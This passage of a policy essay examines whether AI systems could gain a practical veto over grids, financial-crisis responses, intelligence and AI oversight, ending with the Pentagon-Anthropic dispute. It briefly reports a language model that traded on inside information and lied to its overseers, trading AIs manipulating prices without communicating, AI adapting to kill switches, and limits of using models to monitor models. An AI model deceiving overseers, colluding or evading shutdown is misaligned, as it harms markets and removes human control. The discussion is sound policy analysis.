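| Switch lines and reactors | Sometimes | Only if their tools keep up | Yes, while staff remain trained | Yes |
| Buy reserve | Yes | Mostly, by comparing forecasts with results | Yes, perhaps at a higher cost | Yes |
| Connect a data centre | Yes | Yes, with engineers to check the studies | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |

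In the first two rows, good rules can make up for the lack of time, but the Iberian blackout shows that bad rules can stay in place for years. Spain kept its voltage limit and manual reactors until the grid collapsed. That was a serious failure of government, but the grid was not a reserved domain, because no machine prevented the government or the regulator from changing either one.

Officials also struggled to find out what had happened. A minister chaired the Spanish inquiry, but it relied on companies to provide information voluntarily, and some of that information never arrived. The inquiry asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed. The obstacle was commercial confidentiality, which a legislature can limit.

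Dependence on AI could grow if companies used it to run the grid closer to its limits. Suppose an AI controller lets the lines into a region carry 1,100 MW safely instead of 1,000. The network company postpones a new line, and new customers gradually use the extra 100 MW. If the regulator later orders the company to switch the controller off, it may have to cut off the equivalent of 200,000 homes on a cold evening, and a new line could take years to build. A regulator could limit this risk by approving such a controller only if the company shows each year how it would supply everyone without it.

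## Could AI systems dictate the response to a financial crisis?

A financial system can collapse quickly when many participants react to the same shock in the same way. Private firms do the trading and lending. Public authorities supervise them, and in a crisis can lend money, guarantee deposits or close a bank. AI could in effect determine the authorities' decisions without making them, because a panic accelerated by AI might leave officials with only one acceptable response.

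### Two trading accidents and a bank run

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment fund started a computer program to sell 75,000 US stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. By about 2.45 the Dow Jones index was down roughly 9 per cent on the day. The futures exchange then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

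When markets opened on 1 August 2012, old code on a server at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, began sending out unwanted orders. The firm had installed new software on its seven other servers but missed that one. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made things worse. When they stopped the orders, the firm held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had not meant to buy.

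The run on Silicon Valley Bank required a decision from a minister. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday 10 March. Together that was about 85 per cent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank that Friday morning. On Sunday evening the government promised to protect all its depositors, including those with more than the insurance limit of $250,000.

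That promise needed two-thirds majorities on the boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, and then the approval of the treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. Elected officials therefore had a say, but that was because the bank closed just before a weekend, which left time to consult them.

### Can a pause give people their time back?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The first two halts do not apply after 3.25 p.m. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger the market-wide rule, which at the time required a fall of at least 10 per cent.

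The record since then is mixed. The 7 per cent rule halted US trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13 per cent on any of them. That fits the idea that pauses calm a market, though nobody knows what prices would have done without them. China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes at 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the second threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening after the first halt. Investors had a reason to sell quickly, because anyone who waited might have been unable to sell until the next day. The authorities suspended the rule after it had closed the market twice in four days.

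A circuit breaker needs a wide enough gap between its thresholds, and regulators can widen it if it proves too narrow. Circuit breakers only work on exchanges, because a bank that stopped paying its depositors for 15 minutes would give all of them a reason to withdraw their money as soon as it reopened.

### How AI could speed up a run

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, each investor must decide whether to stay or run (sell or withdraw). Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while a successful run costs and pays nothing. A crisis happens if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience, θ, a number roughly between 0 and 1.

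The investor who is just undecided has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying is worthwhile only if θ × b is greater than c. The system tips into crisis when θ falls below c/b. But human investors are slow, and only a fraction p of their attempts to run succeed. AI investors always succeed. If AI makes up a share µ of investors, the tipping point becomes

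θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ].

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. Suppose c is 4, b is 10 and p is one half. Without AI, a crisis happens when resilience is below 0.2. That threshold rises to 0.3 if AI makes half of the decisions and to 0.4 if it makes all of them. If every level of resilience from 0 to 1 is equally likely, moving from no AI to full AI decision-making doubles the chance of a crisis from 20 to 40 per cent.

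This result depends on how much money can leave in time, whether or not AI moves it. A banking app that lets people move money in seconds also raises p and has the same effect, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers emptied it without AI agents. The formula puts the danger highest when no slow investors are left, so the danger does not depend on AI being faster than humans.

In the model, better information makes the outcome more extreme without moving the tipping point, because investors will all run if they can all see clearly that resilience is just below it. Shared information is more dangerous because, if AI systems learn from the same data and follow the same public signals, the expectation that everyone will stay and the expectation that everyone will run can both be self-fulfilling, and a rumour may decide which happens.

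凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI programs traded with each other. The programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by reacting repeatedly to each other's moves. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. It traded illegally on inside information, then lied to its overseers about doing so. Both results come from laboratory settings, so they are limited evidence of how thousands of such systems would behave in a real panic.

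More direct evidence may come from Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's tests will focus on herding.

### What firms let AI do now

In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), one main reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable for the gains to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger to grow, "potentially rapidly".

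In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, published survey figures on this. The results in the table are from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
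| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. Only 105 firms answered these questions, and they described their own practices, so the survey may miss the boldest users. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网. A separate survey by Hong Kong's regulator found that 30 per cent of firms used agentic AI, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

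These figures weaken the claim in World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that competition will force every bank to adopt autonomous AI and leave supervisors "no choice but to go along". Competition has not yet forced the largest firms to do so, though it could if one of them started making a lot of money with autonomous AI.

Firms have come to depend on suppliers much faster than they have handed decisions to AI. Third parties provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms in the British survey consider highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Three cloud companies account for 79 per cent of reported cloud and computing relationships. Three companies also account for 54 per cent of relationships with AI model providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For their highly material third-party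 systems, 81 per cent of firms rely on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has similar worries. In 2024 it named dependence on third parties and correlated market behaviour among AI's main risks. In a later report on how authorities monitor AI, the FSB (2025) examined what happens when many institutions rely on a few critical providers that would be hard to replace. In June 2026 it proposed 12 sound practices for firms adopting AI, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). These mostly cover how each firm governs its own systems, and a market can become unstable even if every firm follows them.

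Two banks that run the same AI model with different data and goals may trade in opposite directions, but one outage would stop both. Counting how many firms share a supplier is therefore a fairly good measure of the risk of a shared outage, but a poor measure of the risk that firms will behave alike. To measure that, regulators would need to give many firms' systems the same simulated shock and see how many sell.

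By November the committee's concern had shifted towards agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thought that widespread use of agents could make deposits and investments move faster and leave authorities less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member, warned that trading agents might collude and make markets more volatile, but he did not ask for new regulations. He argued that delegating to an agent with its own agenda is an old problem in finance.

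### Supervision by software

Supervisors have much more time to act than traders do, so AI is more likely to influence them by selecting the information they see. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the FCA's plan for a "market first responder agent" to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions, which would free staff for harder cases.

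Suppose the agent flags 90 of those firms a month and officials investigate them all. They may investigate those 90 well and never look at a fraud among the other 8,910. Investigating 20 unflagged firms at random each month would give officials some chance of noticing what the agent misses, and would keep a few of them in practice at finding problems without it.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expected AI to spread within financial authorities "by stealth", taking over increasingly senior work even where the authorities preferred to be cautious. They now want authorities to build their own expertise and AI systems, and to connect those systems directly to private banks' AI. A central bank's AI could then query the banks' AIs on how they would respond to an action such as an emergency loan, combine the answers, and repeat the process until it had a forecast for the whole market. The Bank of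 England has run a similar exercise with people, but it took much longer and had only two rounds.

Such links could improve the design of a rescue, but they would also give the banks' AI systems a way to influence it. A bank has a reason to predict disaster if it expects that to get it a bigger loan, and its AI might learn to do so without being told to. The bank also wouldn't have to do what its AI said it would do in a simulation.

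The authority's own AI may also be least reliable in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that people come to trust such systems on routine tasks with plenty of data, while each financial crisis differs in its details and depends on how politicians will react, which no dataset records. A treasury secretary shown a confident forecast of collapse would have little basis for disagreeing. A second opinion might not help much, because Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most banks and public authorities to end up running the same few models. Among authorities, he describes the Bank of Korea as the exception because it has its own platform. The central bank and the banks it is trying to rescue could then make the same mistake.

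### Public money before a minister can refuse

Danielsson and Uthemann's most far-reaching proposal is for central banks to set up lending facilities that activate automatically. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, but the two economists think that may be too slow once AI has compressed a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. An automatic facility could also prevent some runs. If the central bank is known to step in when prices fall by 10 per cent, traders' systems gain nothing by coordinating on a strategy that pays off only if prices fall by 20 per cent.

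If this argument is right, public money could be committed before a minister had a chance to refuse, but each step in the argument is open to question.

Crises may well get faster, but the authorities can slow some of them down. Customers' AI agents can drain a bank's deposits only if they have permission to move money, and some institutions already restrict automated access to accounts. A regulator could require a delay of a few hours on very large transfers. The delay would annoy companies with wages to pay, and some customers might withdraw their money early to avoid it.

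Officials also might not be too slow. They had more than two days to respond to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, although they might have had only a night if payments had run at weekends. Much of a rescue is legal and technical work that staff can prepare in advance, and a minister who has already read the plan may need only half an hour to approve it.

Even when half an hour is too long to wait, automatic lending has drawbacks that a trading halt does not. Firms that can count on a rescue at a known price may take bigger risks. Traders who expected to profit from the lending could also push prices down to the level that triggers it.

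Elected officials can keep control over public money even when it is committed in advance. Deposit insurance already pays out without a minister's approval, and it prevents runs because depositors trust that they will be paid. Legislators chose that arrangement and set its limit. They could likewise cap how much an automatic facility may lend without a minister's approval.

Suppose that in a panic, firms want to borrow $40 billion an hour and the minister needs 90 minutes to decide. The cap on lending would have to be $60 billion to cover that time. If the central bank lends $90 against every $100 of bonds, it loses nothing as long as the bonds stay above $90. If they fell to $80 and every borrower failed, it would lose about $6.7 billion. A legislature can debate whether to accept that risk. An unlimited guarantee of bank debts would be much harder to defend, because nobody could say beforehand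 what it might cost.

In the United States, the treasury secretary must already approve the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes, and approving an automatic one would be an ordinary use of that power. The programme becomes a problem if a later secretary inherits it, does not understand what triggers it, and finds that announcing its end would cause the panic it was meant to prevent.

### Markets and generals

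Valenzuela included owners of capital among those who could impose a reserved domain. The threat of a market collapse can deter a government from a lawful choice much as a general's threat can. For example, on 23 September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts. Government bond prices fell sharply, which forced pension funds to sell bonds to raise cash and pushed prices down further. Five days after the announcement, the Bank of England had to step in. By 17 October the chancellor had lost his job and his successor had reversed almost all the cuts.

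No AI system was responsible, and part of what happened was not a veto. Lenders are entitled to charge a government more when they think its plans have become riskier, and voters may want to know that lenders think so. The forced selling was different, because it resulted from how pension funds had borrowed and was not evidence about the quality of the government's budget. Faster and more similar trading systems could increase this kind of selling. A minister might then drop a sound policy to avoid a panic that had little to do with the policy's merits.

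Unlike the threat from Chile's army, a run has no leader who can accept an offer or call it off. Aylwin's ministers could negotiate with Pinochet, and Frei's government could offer the army a pay rise. But a government can remove the cause of a run without confronting anyone. After 2022 British regulators made the pension funds concerned hold more cash for emergencies, and the Financial Policy Committee judged that the funds had remained resilient in the turbulent markets of early 2026.

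### Applying the four tests

The table assumes current technology and competently staffed authorities. "In time" applies to exchanges and regulators in the first two rows and to ministers in the others.

| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a falling market | No | Yes, afterwards | Yes, since fixed thresholds are enough | Yes |
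| Choose which firms to investigate | Yes | Yes, if they also check unflagged firms | Yes, but for fewer firms | Yes |
| Lend in an emergency | Usually, with plans prepared | Poorly, since crises are rare and differ | Yes | Yes, including a cap on automatic loans |
| Close a bank or guarantee its deposits | Only just | Partly, from its accounts | Yes | Yes, but a panic may leave one option |

Crisis lending is where ministers come closest to losing control to AI systems, because they must decide quickly and on weak evidence. But they still hold the legal power to approve it, and central banks can lend without AI. Central banks' independence from ministers makes little difference here, since legislators granted it and can set terms for the use of public money.

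The fallback column covers only the authorities' own systems, and authorities may find private systems harder to stop. The Bank of England is researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has said that relying on a human to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) objects that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, because firms will depend on the systems, and that AI may anticipate the kill switch and adapt to it.

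His first objection is more convincing for now. Stopping an agent does not close its trades, as Knight found when it was left with billions of dollars in unwanted shares. If a regulator switched off the agents of 50 firms in the middle of a panic, their staff would have to manage those positions by hand, and the market would lose many of its buyers along with its sellers. At present, few firms would be affected. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) notes that the FCA already expects firms to keep fallback options for their AI systems. A regulator could test these fallbacks by making a large trading firm run for a day without its agents while markets are calm.

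## Which less obvious areas meet the same test?

Cyber defence, missile warning, targeting, electricity and finance all involve some decisions that people must make within minutes, if they can make them at all. In other areas, such as intelligence analysis, the oversight of AI itself, benefits and taxes, a government may have weeks or years to decide. An AI system can then gain a practical veto only through opacity or dependence. Courts, journalists and voters also have time to respond, although outsiders can see far more of a benefits office than of an intelligence agency.

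### Intelligence without an analyst

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. In June 2025 its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said that it routinely circulated some products that no person had touched, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each is labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and some go to the highest levels of government. Software writes the label, which also shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result.

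Whitworth also announced that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US military operations, by June 2026. Tom's Hardware repeated this plan in March 2026 but relied on a quotation from June 2025. It still called Whitworth the director, although Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp had replaced him by November 2025, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community, Department of War Welcome LTG Michele Bredenkamp* (2025).

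It is unclear whether the agency met the deadline. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that on 16 June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described a process that still relied on people. Computer vision helps analysts know which images to look at, he said, and the analysts then work out what the images mean. Fully automatic products could exist alongside that process, as they did a year earlier.

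The phrase "100 percent machine-generated" also covers both an automatic count of ships in a harbour and a judgement that the fleet is about to attack. A commander can check the count against the image but has no such easy way to check the judgement. Whitworth himself said that targeting, warning and safe navigation may need a person to double-check the model.

### Choosing what a president hears about

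The choice of which images to look at, which Baker remarked on, may matter more than who writes the final report. An analyst can correct a wrong label only on an image they open. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" among the benefits of the agency's part of Maven, so what the software classifies as abnormal helps determine what they study.

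Suppose a satellite photographs a new missile site, and the software ranks the image so low that nobody looks at it. The president could still negotiate over the site, expose it publicly or bomb it, but doesn't know there is anything to decide. The palace eunuchs in Niu's account had a similar power over Tang emperors when they chose which reports arrived first.

Control of information can keep anyone from trying to make a decision, so there may never be a dispute that reveals who is in charge. That makes it harder to detect than a practical veto, such as that of a grid controller that an operator cannot switch off.

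Random checks of the images that the software rejects can help. Suppose it rejects 10,000 images a day, ten of which show a type of missile shelter that it doesn't recognise. If analysts open 100 of these images at random each day, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a shelter each day and a 95 per cent chance over 30 days. If only one rejected image a day shows a shelter, the chance over 30 days falls to 26 per cent. The checks would therefore probably expose a building programme, but could easily miss a single site.

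Human analysts can mislead a government just as badly. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Congress authorised a war that month. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. But the full assessment showed that the State Department's analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that the Energy Department's experts doubted a key piece of evidence for it. If every agency relied on the same model to interpret the evidence, there might be no disagreement to record.

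Leaders can also ignore the intelligence they receive. In June 2025 President Trump publicly rejected his intelligence chief's assessment that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Presidents also have other sources, including allies, diplomats and commercial satellite companies. Controlling one agency's reports therefore limits a president's choices most when the other sources are missing or depend on the same software.

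The agency's dependence on AI is growing. Bredenkamp told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that AI was "necessary" to process exponentially increasing volumes of data. She was asking for money, but the pressure to use AI is real. Whitworth (2025) reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the publication rate of key products had risen nearly eightfold in three years. The number of analysts almost certainly did not grow that much, so without its newer tools the agency would probably give the government much less information.

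Maven is also spreading beyond intelligence. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, and the military now uses it for logistics, force readiness and budgeting data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Each old system the Pentagon retires makes Maven harder to withdraw, and a defence secretary who considered cutting it might have to use Maven to estimate the savings.

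Meanwhile, responsibility for Maven has shifted. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that from 2022, NGA handled the computer vision and the Pentagon's AI office handled the text-based functions. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary gave the AI office full oversight of the Maven Smart System. Putting one office in charge should make it easier for Congress to know whom to question.

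The Pentagon's inspector general has examined how NGA integrated Maven, which is an outside check. But the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. Its public summary lists one recommendation, which remains open and is also classified. Legislators with access to the report can ask why the recommendation is still open, but voters and most experts cannot know what it is.

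### Using AI to check AI

To regulate AI, a government needs to know what a system can do and whether it behaves as its developer claims. Developers increasingly rely on AI for their own research, including to judge the results. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the 26 per cent on ratings by its own models.

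OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Developers also use AI models to monitor other models for signs of misconduct.

All these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. They also measure how much work the models do, not how much control they have. A programmer who requests code, reads it and accepts it is still making the decision, even if Claude wrote every line. The 26 per cent is harder to interpret, because anyone who wants to check it must read a large sample of research records or ask another model to read them.

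A regulator would face the same problem. Suppose it receives 100,000 records of an AI agent's work and wants to know how often the agent exceeded its authority. Its staff cannot read them all, so a second model sorts the records, and the staff spend ten minutes on each of 300 records picked at random from those the model marked as harmless.

If they find no violations, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the supposedly harmless records are violations, since the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly three divided by the size of the random sample. That could still leave nearly 1,000 violations. Lowering that maximum to about ten would take 5,000 hours, because they would have to read 30,000 records. A small staff can therefore catch a common fault but not a rare one, and a single serious breach may matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

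Having a third model check the second may add little if both make the same mistakes, just as checking satellite data against radar data may add little if one program interprets both. Models from the same developer, or trained on each other's output, may well share mistakes. A regulator without its own model would also have to rent its checker from one of the companies it regulates, so it would have several reports that the agent was safe but no independent evidence.

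Governments have some ability to test models themselves. NGA has written formal evaluation criteria and had accredited two AI models by 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). But NGA's former chief AI officer writes in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* that the greatest risk is the lack of a sophisticated framework for judging the most advanced models before the armed forces use them.

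These accounts are compatible, because some models are much easier to test than others. An agency can test an aircraft-detection model on images in which people have already marked the aircraft. No similar set of correct answers exists for a general-purpose model that might be used both to summarise a treaty and to plan a supply route.

Officials can check some of an AI system's answers by hiding known violations among the records, much as the Pentagon could hide false targets in its exercises. This works only for violations that somebody has thought of. Officials may depend on the developer to tell them about the rest, as the Australian government did after the breach of its health statistics portal.

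### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013, after news of organised benefit fraud, politicians wanted stricter checks. That year the authority introduced a risk classification model, a self-learning algorithm that scored applications on how likely they were to be wrong (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but had no information about why the model had selected them.

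A small mistake could then ruin a family. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and the authority interpreted the law as requiring those who could not prove they had paid their full share to return the entire allowance. A family that had received 10,000 euros and paid 300 euros too little would owe the full 10,000. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many fell into severe debt. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and later counts were higher.

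Warnings had little effect for years. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had wronged one large group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman called for compensation that August. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept upholding the repayment rule until October 2019.

By then the parents had persistent allies, including their lawyers, the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Some parents who asked for their files received page after page that officials had blacked out. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

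The resignation did Rutte little political harm, since an election was due two months later anyway. His party won the most seats, and he led the next government. The change in policy mattered more, because the authority stopped using the model and the government promised at least 30,000 euros to each wronged parent, or at least 780 million euros for 26,000 parents. The payments took years and could not undo the harm already done to the families.

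It is debatable how much of this was the algorithm's fault. A human fraud team had singled out some of the worst-treated families because they used the same childminding agency. The repayment rule came from officials and judges, and would have ruined families even if people had chosen every case. The model influenced who came under suspicion and made that suspicion hard to contest, because neither the parent nor the reviewing official could see the reason for it. But officials' ordinary secrecy and reluctance to admit mistakes probably did more to prolong the scandal.

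Benefits were not a reserved domain, because the authority could pay the allowance without the model and ministers could have changed the rule at any time. Elected officials had wanted strict enforcement, and many were slow to examine how it affected people.

Dependence on ordinary software has caused a different kind of delay in the same country. In December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the tax on savings and investments violated the rights of people whose actual returns were lower than the law assumed. The government planned a replacement for 2025 but postponed it to 2028, partly because the tax authority needed time to change its computer systems. Ministers had the legal power and a strong reason to act, but they could not make the change when they wanted to. An AI system that had replaced both the old software and the staff who understood the rules could make such delays longer.

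### Applying the four tests

The table assumes current technology. "In time" refers to elected officials and the people who advise them.

| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on an intelligence report | Usually | Only with evidence from other sources | Yes, but with far fewer images studied | Yes, though few people know what the rules leave out |
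| Approve an advanced AI model | Yes, if they see it before release | Poorly, if their checker shares its faults | Only for a small sample of its work | Yes, but they may not be able to tell whether it complies |
| Change how an agency pays benefits | Yes | Yes, by following individual cases | Yes, while trained staff remain | Yes, though old software can delay it |

Having time to correct a mistake helps only if someone knows about it. Dutch parents received letters demanding money, so they knew something was wrong and could take the letters to a lawyer, a reporter or a member of parliament. When software ranks a satellite image too low, nobody is notified. Courts and elections can do little about such a mistake unless an insider or a later event reveals it.

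AI oversight has the weakest answers in the table, and other areas depend on it. A minister who wants to know whether a grid controller or a targeting system is reliable will probably ask the same small group of evaluators. If the evaluators cannot check an AI system without relying on a similar one, the minister may fail the judgement test in those areas too, even with plenty of time to decide.

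## Who would hold the veto: the AI systems, their suppliers or the officials who run them?

Chile's presidents knew who was blocking them, but a minister who cannot change how an AI system runs a power grid or a benefits office may find it much harder to say who holds the veto. It could be the company that supplies the system, the officials who run it, or nobody. The AI system itself is currently the least likely holder, though recent tests and incidents have made that less certain.

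### An army and an AI-run function

| | Chile's army after 1990 | An AI-run function today |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Officers trained together under one commander | Copies of one model behave alike, but a government may use several unrelated models |
| Interests of its own | Budgets, careers and protection from prosecution | None that anyone has established, though suppliers and staff have theirs |
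| Ability to coordinate | A chain of command | Only where systems can communicate |
| Credible threat | Troops on alert and commandos near the palace | None needed if switching it off would do serious harm |
| Claim to guard the nation | Written into the 1980 constitution | Only what suppliers or officials claim on its behalf |

The two cases are most alike in that officials want to avoid damage. Pinochet had to make threats because Chile could have managed without him as army commander. Switching off an indispensable AI system would itself cause harm, so officials are deterred even if nobody makes a threat or a demand.

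The comparison with Chile's army fails most clearly because AI systems do not share interests as army units do. When an inquiry into cheques made out to Pinochet's son troubled the army in 1990, units across almost the whole country went on alert. An AI system that controls a power grid should not fail because a ministry has withdrawn a model that checks tax returns. A government can therefore take functions back one at a time, starting with the easiest. A ministry can also test a withdrawal by switching a system off on a quiet Sunday and seeing what stops working, whereas Aylwin could not find out how the army would react to Pinochet's dismissal without risking a coup.

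AI systems may have an even stronger shared identity than an army. Soldiers need years of training and discipline to act alike, whereas copies of the same model tend to do so from the start. So if one copy refuses a certain kind of request, the copies in other departments probably will too, which could look like a coordinated refusal even if none of them had communicated.

Suppliers resemble an army more than the AI systems they sell do, because a company has interests, managers who can coordinate its actions, and sometimes a view about what is good for the country. In 2026 the US government accused one supplier of seeking a veto.

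### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

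In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a lawful-use clause.

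Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second option implied Claude was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

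Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with it. The war with Iran began the following day, and US forces used Claude to support it, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

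Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. He relied mainly on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, warned that a "hostile" Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract in an email, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin, in California, first ruled for the company on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

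| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

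The difference in wording explains much of this. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it. The law before the appeals court covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

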